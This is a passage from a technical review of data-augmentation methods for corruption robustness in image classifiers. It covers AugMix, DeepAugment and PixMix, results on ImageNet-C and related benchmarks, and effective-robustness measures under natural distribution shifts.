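MSD can't explain every drop. Repainting also lost most of its benefit, even though repainted images look unlike any of the benchmark's corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting mainly helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are rarer in the new set.

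### AugMix

Broad augmentations kept more of their benefit, and AugMix shows how to make an augmentation broad without destroying the picture. Applying many changes in a row soon makes an image unrecognisable, so Hendrycks and colleagues blend the results of several short chains:

1. Make three copies of the image, and apply a random chain of one to three operations, such as rotation or posterising, to each.
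2. Average the copies with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again in a random proportion.

For example, the three chains might turn a pixel with the value 0.60 into 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.46. If the original has a share of 0.4 in the final blend, the pixel's final value is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 0.52.

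AugMix also adds a penalty for inconsistent predictions. The network sees the original and two AugMix versions of it, and gives each one a list of class probabilities, p₁, p₂ and p₃. With M as the average of the three lists, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS = ( KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M) ) / 3,

where KL(p‖M) = Σ p log(p/M), summed over the classes. It is zero when all three predictions agree. If there are two classes and the network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, M is 0.7 and the penalty is about 0.19. The full loss is the usual one on the original image plus λ times this penalty.

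On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet's error was 26.9% with ordinary training and 17.0% with a single random chain per image. Adding the penalty lowered it to 14.7%, blending without the penalty lowered it to 13.1%, and using both lowered it to 11.2%.

Clean accuracy rose too, from 94.8% to 95.1%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.6%, and its mCE fell from 80.6 to 68.4. Longer training may explain part of the gain in clean accuracy, since AugMix ran for 180 epochs.

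Hendrycks and colleagues' augmentation excludes noise, blur and every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, such as contrast changes. But blending shifted copies of an image has an effect similar to blur, and two of the largest reductions in error were on motion blur and zoom blur.

### DeepAugment and PixMix

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, introduced DeepAugment, a method for distorting training images. It randomly zeroes, negates or transposes some of the weights and internal values of a network built for another job, such as sharpening or compressing pictures, then passes each image through that network. The distorted image usually still shows the same object. Training uses the clean images together with two distorted copies of each.

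| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Speckle noise | 75.8% | 68.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 53.6 |

AugMix and DeepAugment each improved both clean accuracy and mCE. Combining them lowered mCE much further, but clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with AugMix alone. A method can thus beat ordinary training on both measures and still face a trade-off when its designers push for more robustness.

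*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) blends training images with pictures from a set of about 14,000 fractals and 4,700 computer-generated patterns that strongly activate parts of a network. It uses these pictures because they have more structure than random noise. The blending adds or multiplies images together in up to four rounds. The table includes the error on ImageNet-C̄, and AugMix runs there without its consistency penalty.

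| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-C̄, error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 78.2 | 61.0% |
| Cutout | 77.4% | 76.9 | 60.2% |
| Repainted images | 74.6% | 70.9 | 57.6% |
| AugMix | 77.2% | 71.0 | 56.5% |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 65.8 | 44.3% |

PixMix lowered the error on the new corruptions by almost 17 points and raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points. But PixMix started from a trained network and continued training it for 90 epochs. Cutout reached the same clean accuracy, although it had slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy in Lopes and colleagues' experiments, so the extra training may have raised clean accuracy for both methods.

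Later work has modified PixMix. *MoireDB* (2025) replaces the fractals, some of which are under copyright, with interference patterns generated from formulas. *IPMix* mixes whole images, patches and single pixels, and reports better corruption robustness without a loss of clean accuracy.

### Held-out corruptions as evidence about the trade-off

PixMix and AugMix are counterexamples to the claim that corruption robustness always lowers clean accuracy. Their results on ImageNet-C̄ are stronger evidence than their results on ImageNet-C, because similarity to the training augmentations can't explain good performance on dissimilar corruptions. But augmentations developed after a test set is published can resemble its corruptions. PixMix's fractals may be more like ImageNet-C̄'s plasma noise and concentric waves than like ImageNet-C's fog or motion blur. Measuring the MSD between PixMix's augmentations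 and each of these corruptions would help to settle this.

Tests on a finite set of corruptions cannot show that a classifier can be robust to all corruptions without losing accuracy. An average over ten corruptions depends heavily on which ten are chosen, as blue-noise sampling shows for Patch Gaussian. Some corruptions may also destroy information about the class or make an image look like another class, in which case no training method could classify every image correctly.

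Failure on held-out corruptions is equally weak evidence about whether the trade-off is inherent. Patch Gaussian's poor result on ImageNet-C̄ shows that its robustness is narrow, but not that wider robustness would have lowered clean accuracy. DeepAugment did better on the new corruptions without such a loss.

Better accuracy on corrupted images is also weak evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks. The PixMix paper reports that on CIFAR-10, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255 produced an error rate of 91.3% with ordinary training and 82.1% with PixMix. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced every tested method's accuracy to zero.

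Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions into training, validation and test sets that are unlike each other. They consider the four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C too similar to the main fifteen to serve as a separate set, but researchers still use them as one. *BIRD* (2025), for example, trained networks on the main fifteen and used the extra four to test what those networks passed on to other networks.

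*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) is more careful because it bases its conclusions about robustness on a second version of its detector, trained without the zoom and brightness changes that overlap with its tests. The version trained with those changes did better on clean images, so their benefit was not limited to the overlapping tests.

### Larger models, more data and current results

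Augmentation might matter less for models that are large or were trained on far more images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* compares the effects of model size and extra training data with those of augmentation, using ResNeXt-101, which has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

| ResNeXt-101 training | Clean accuracy | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 66.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9% | 44.5 |
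| Pretraining on 1 billion Instagram images | 82.2% | 51.7 |

Augmentation improved corruption robustness more than a thousandfold increase in labelled data did, but the extra data improved clean accuracy more. The same augmentations lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raised the larger network's by 0.6. These are small differences between single runs, but they fit Lopes and colleagues' suggestion that large models lose less clean accuracy when they are made more robust.

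However, pretraining has an advantage on unfamiliar corruptions. In Mintun and colleagues' tests, the Instagram network's average error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C̄, so its robustness carried over almost completely.

More recent training recipes combine stronger augmentation with better optimisation. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a recipe raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%. It also lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 66.5 on ImageNet-C and from 79.4 to 66.1 on ImageNet-C̄. Unlike with the older augmentations, the gain was at least as large on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C̄. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the rest of the recipe.

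ConvNeXt-Base, a newer design, reached 84.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 53.6 with a modern training recipe. Its clean accuracy is 4 points higher than that of the augmented ResNeXt-101 from 2020, but it is clearly less robust on ImageNet-C. Augmentation for robustness is therefore still useful, even though clean accuracy has improved.

The trade-off also appears in new methods. *Suppress and Diversify* keeps the internal features that corruption changes least and replaces the others with altered copies. This lowered ConvNeXt-Base's mCE to 50.7, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 82.9%. On VGG19, an older network, the method improved both.

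On small images, *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C. The method trains classifiers on generated images repainted in other styles, combined with simple random changes. A Wide ResNet trained with AugMix had reached 88.8% on CIFAR-10-C.

ImageNet-C no longer tests the largest models on unfamiliar corruptions. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that images collected from the web already include blur and compression artifacts, and that recent scores on the older benchmarks are levelling off, so it is unclear whether a high score reflects general robustness or earlier exposure. LAION-C introduces six distortions designed to be rare even in web data, which proved difficult for models including GPT-4o and Gemini.

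Noise remains a weakness of some pretrained models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and other networks, and found that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across them. Training with noise might therefore still help such models, but this finding doesn't show that it would, or that adding noise to only a patch of the image would work best.

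Patch noise now seems to have a minor role. FastDINOv2 used it in 2025, and IPMix keeps the idea of changing an image patch by patch. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* cites Patch Gaussian but adds noise to whole images. It also says Patch Gaussian protects against localised corruptions, although Lopes and colleagues tested it on whole-image corruptions.

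### Effective robustness

As with the mCE, a better score on changed images may only reflect higher clean accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) has this problem because it divides the errors of models that answer questions about images by those of the model with the lowest clean accuracy. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-30B's error was between 56% and 71% of the reference model's, but some of that advantage must come from its higher accuracy on clean images.

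Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, propose a correction. They plot the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models on the standard test set (acc₁) against their accuracy on a changed one (acc₂). A curve β fitted to these points predicts acc₂ from acc₁. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it lies above the curve:

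ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

They also define relative robustness, which compares a model f′ trained for robustness with the original model f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive. Suppose ordinary models with 76% clean accuracy get 63% on new images, and those with 70% get 56%. Robust training lowers a model's accuracy from 76% to 70% on clean images and from 63% to 58% on new ones. Its effective robustness is +2 points, because it gets 58% where an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy gets 56%. Its relative robustness is −5 points, because it got 63% before robust training. The original model is therefore still the better choice for both kinds of image.

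Adversarially trained models showed the same pattern in a test on neighbouring video frames, where a model had to classify every one of several nearly identical pictures correctly. Their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points and their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

### From artificial corruptions to natural changes

Taori and colleagues used these measures on 204 models to test whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. One natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. For ordinary models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

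Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural tests, and it didn't do so reliably. The best models trained on extra data gained 1 to 2 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but one trained on 300 million images gained none. Training on smaller subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone doesn't explain the gains.

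*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes the general conclusion. Its tests include 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. In another test, networks learn to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs and then classify shops in France. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50.

| Training | Blurry photographs | Renditions | Shops in France |
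| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.7% | 63.9% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 56.9% | 62.1% | 57.4% |
| AugMix | 54.4% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 54.2% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 51.7% | 53.2% | – |

The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error by 7 points on blurry photographs and almost 11 on renditions. Higher clean accuracy can't explain these gains, because the combination slightly lowered clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues reached the same conclusion about renditions, where they found that the combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. However, the gain on real blur was much smaller than on ImageNet-C's artificial blur, where the error fell from 65% to 45%.

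Mintun and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, because gains carry over when the natural change resembles the artificial one. Blurry photographs resemble artificially blurred test images. The photographs in ImageNetV2 have no added noise or blur, so there is little reason to expect an augmentation against either to help. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring the distances between the artificial and natural changes in the two studies.

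Speckle noise, the method in the table closest to Patch Gaussian, helped little. Its gain of 1.8 points on blurry photographs is not much larger than the standard error for 1,000 images, about 1.6 points. In the shop experiment, it raised the error even on new North American photographs, from 27.2% to 28.5%. DeepAugment raised that error to 30.5%, although it had improved clean accuracy on ImageNet. An augmentation's effect on clean accuracy therefore depends on the task as well as the method.
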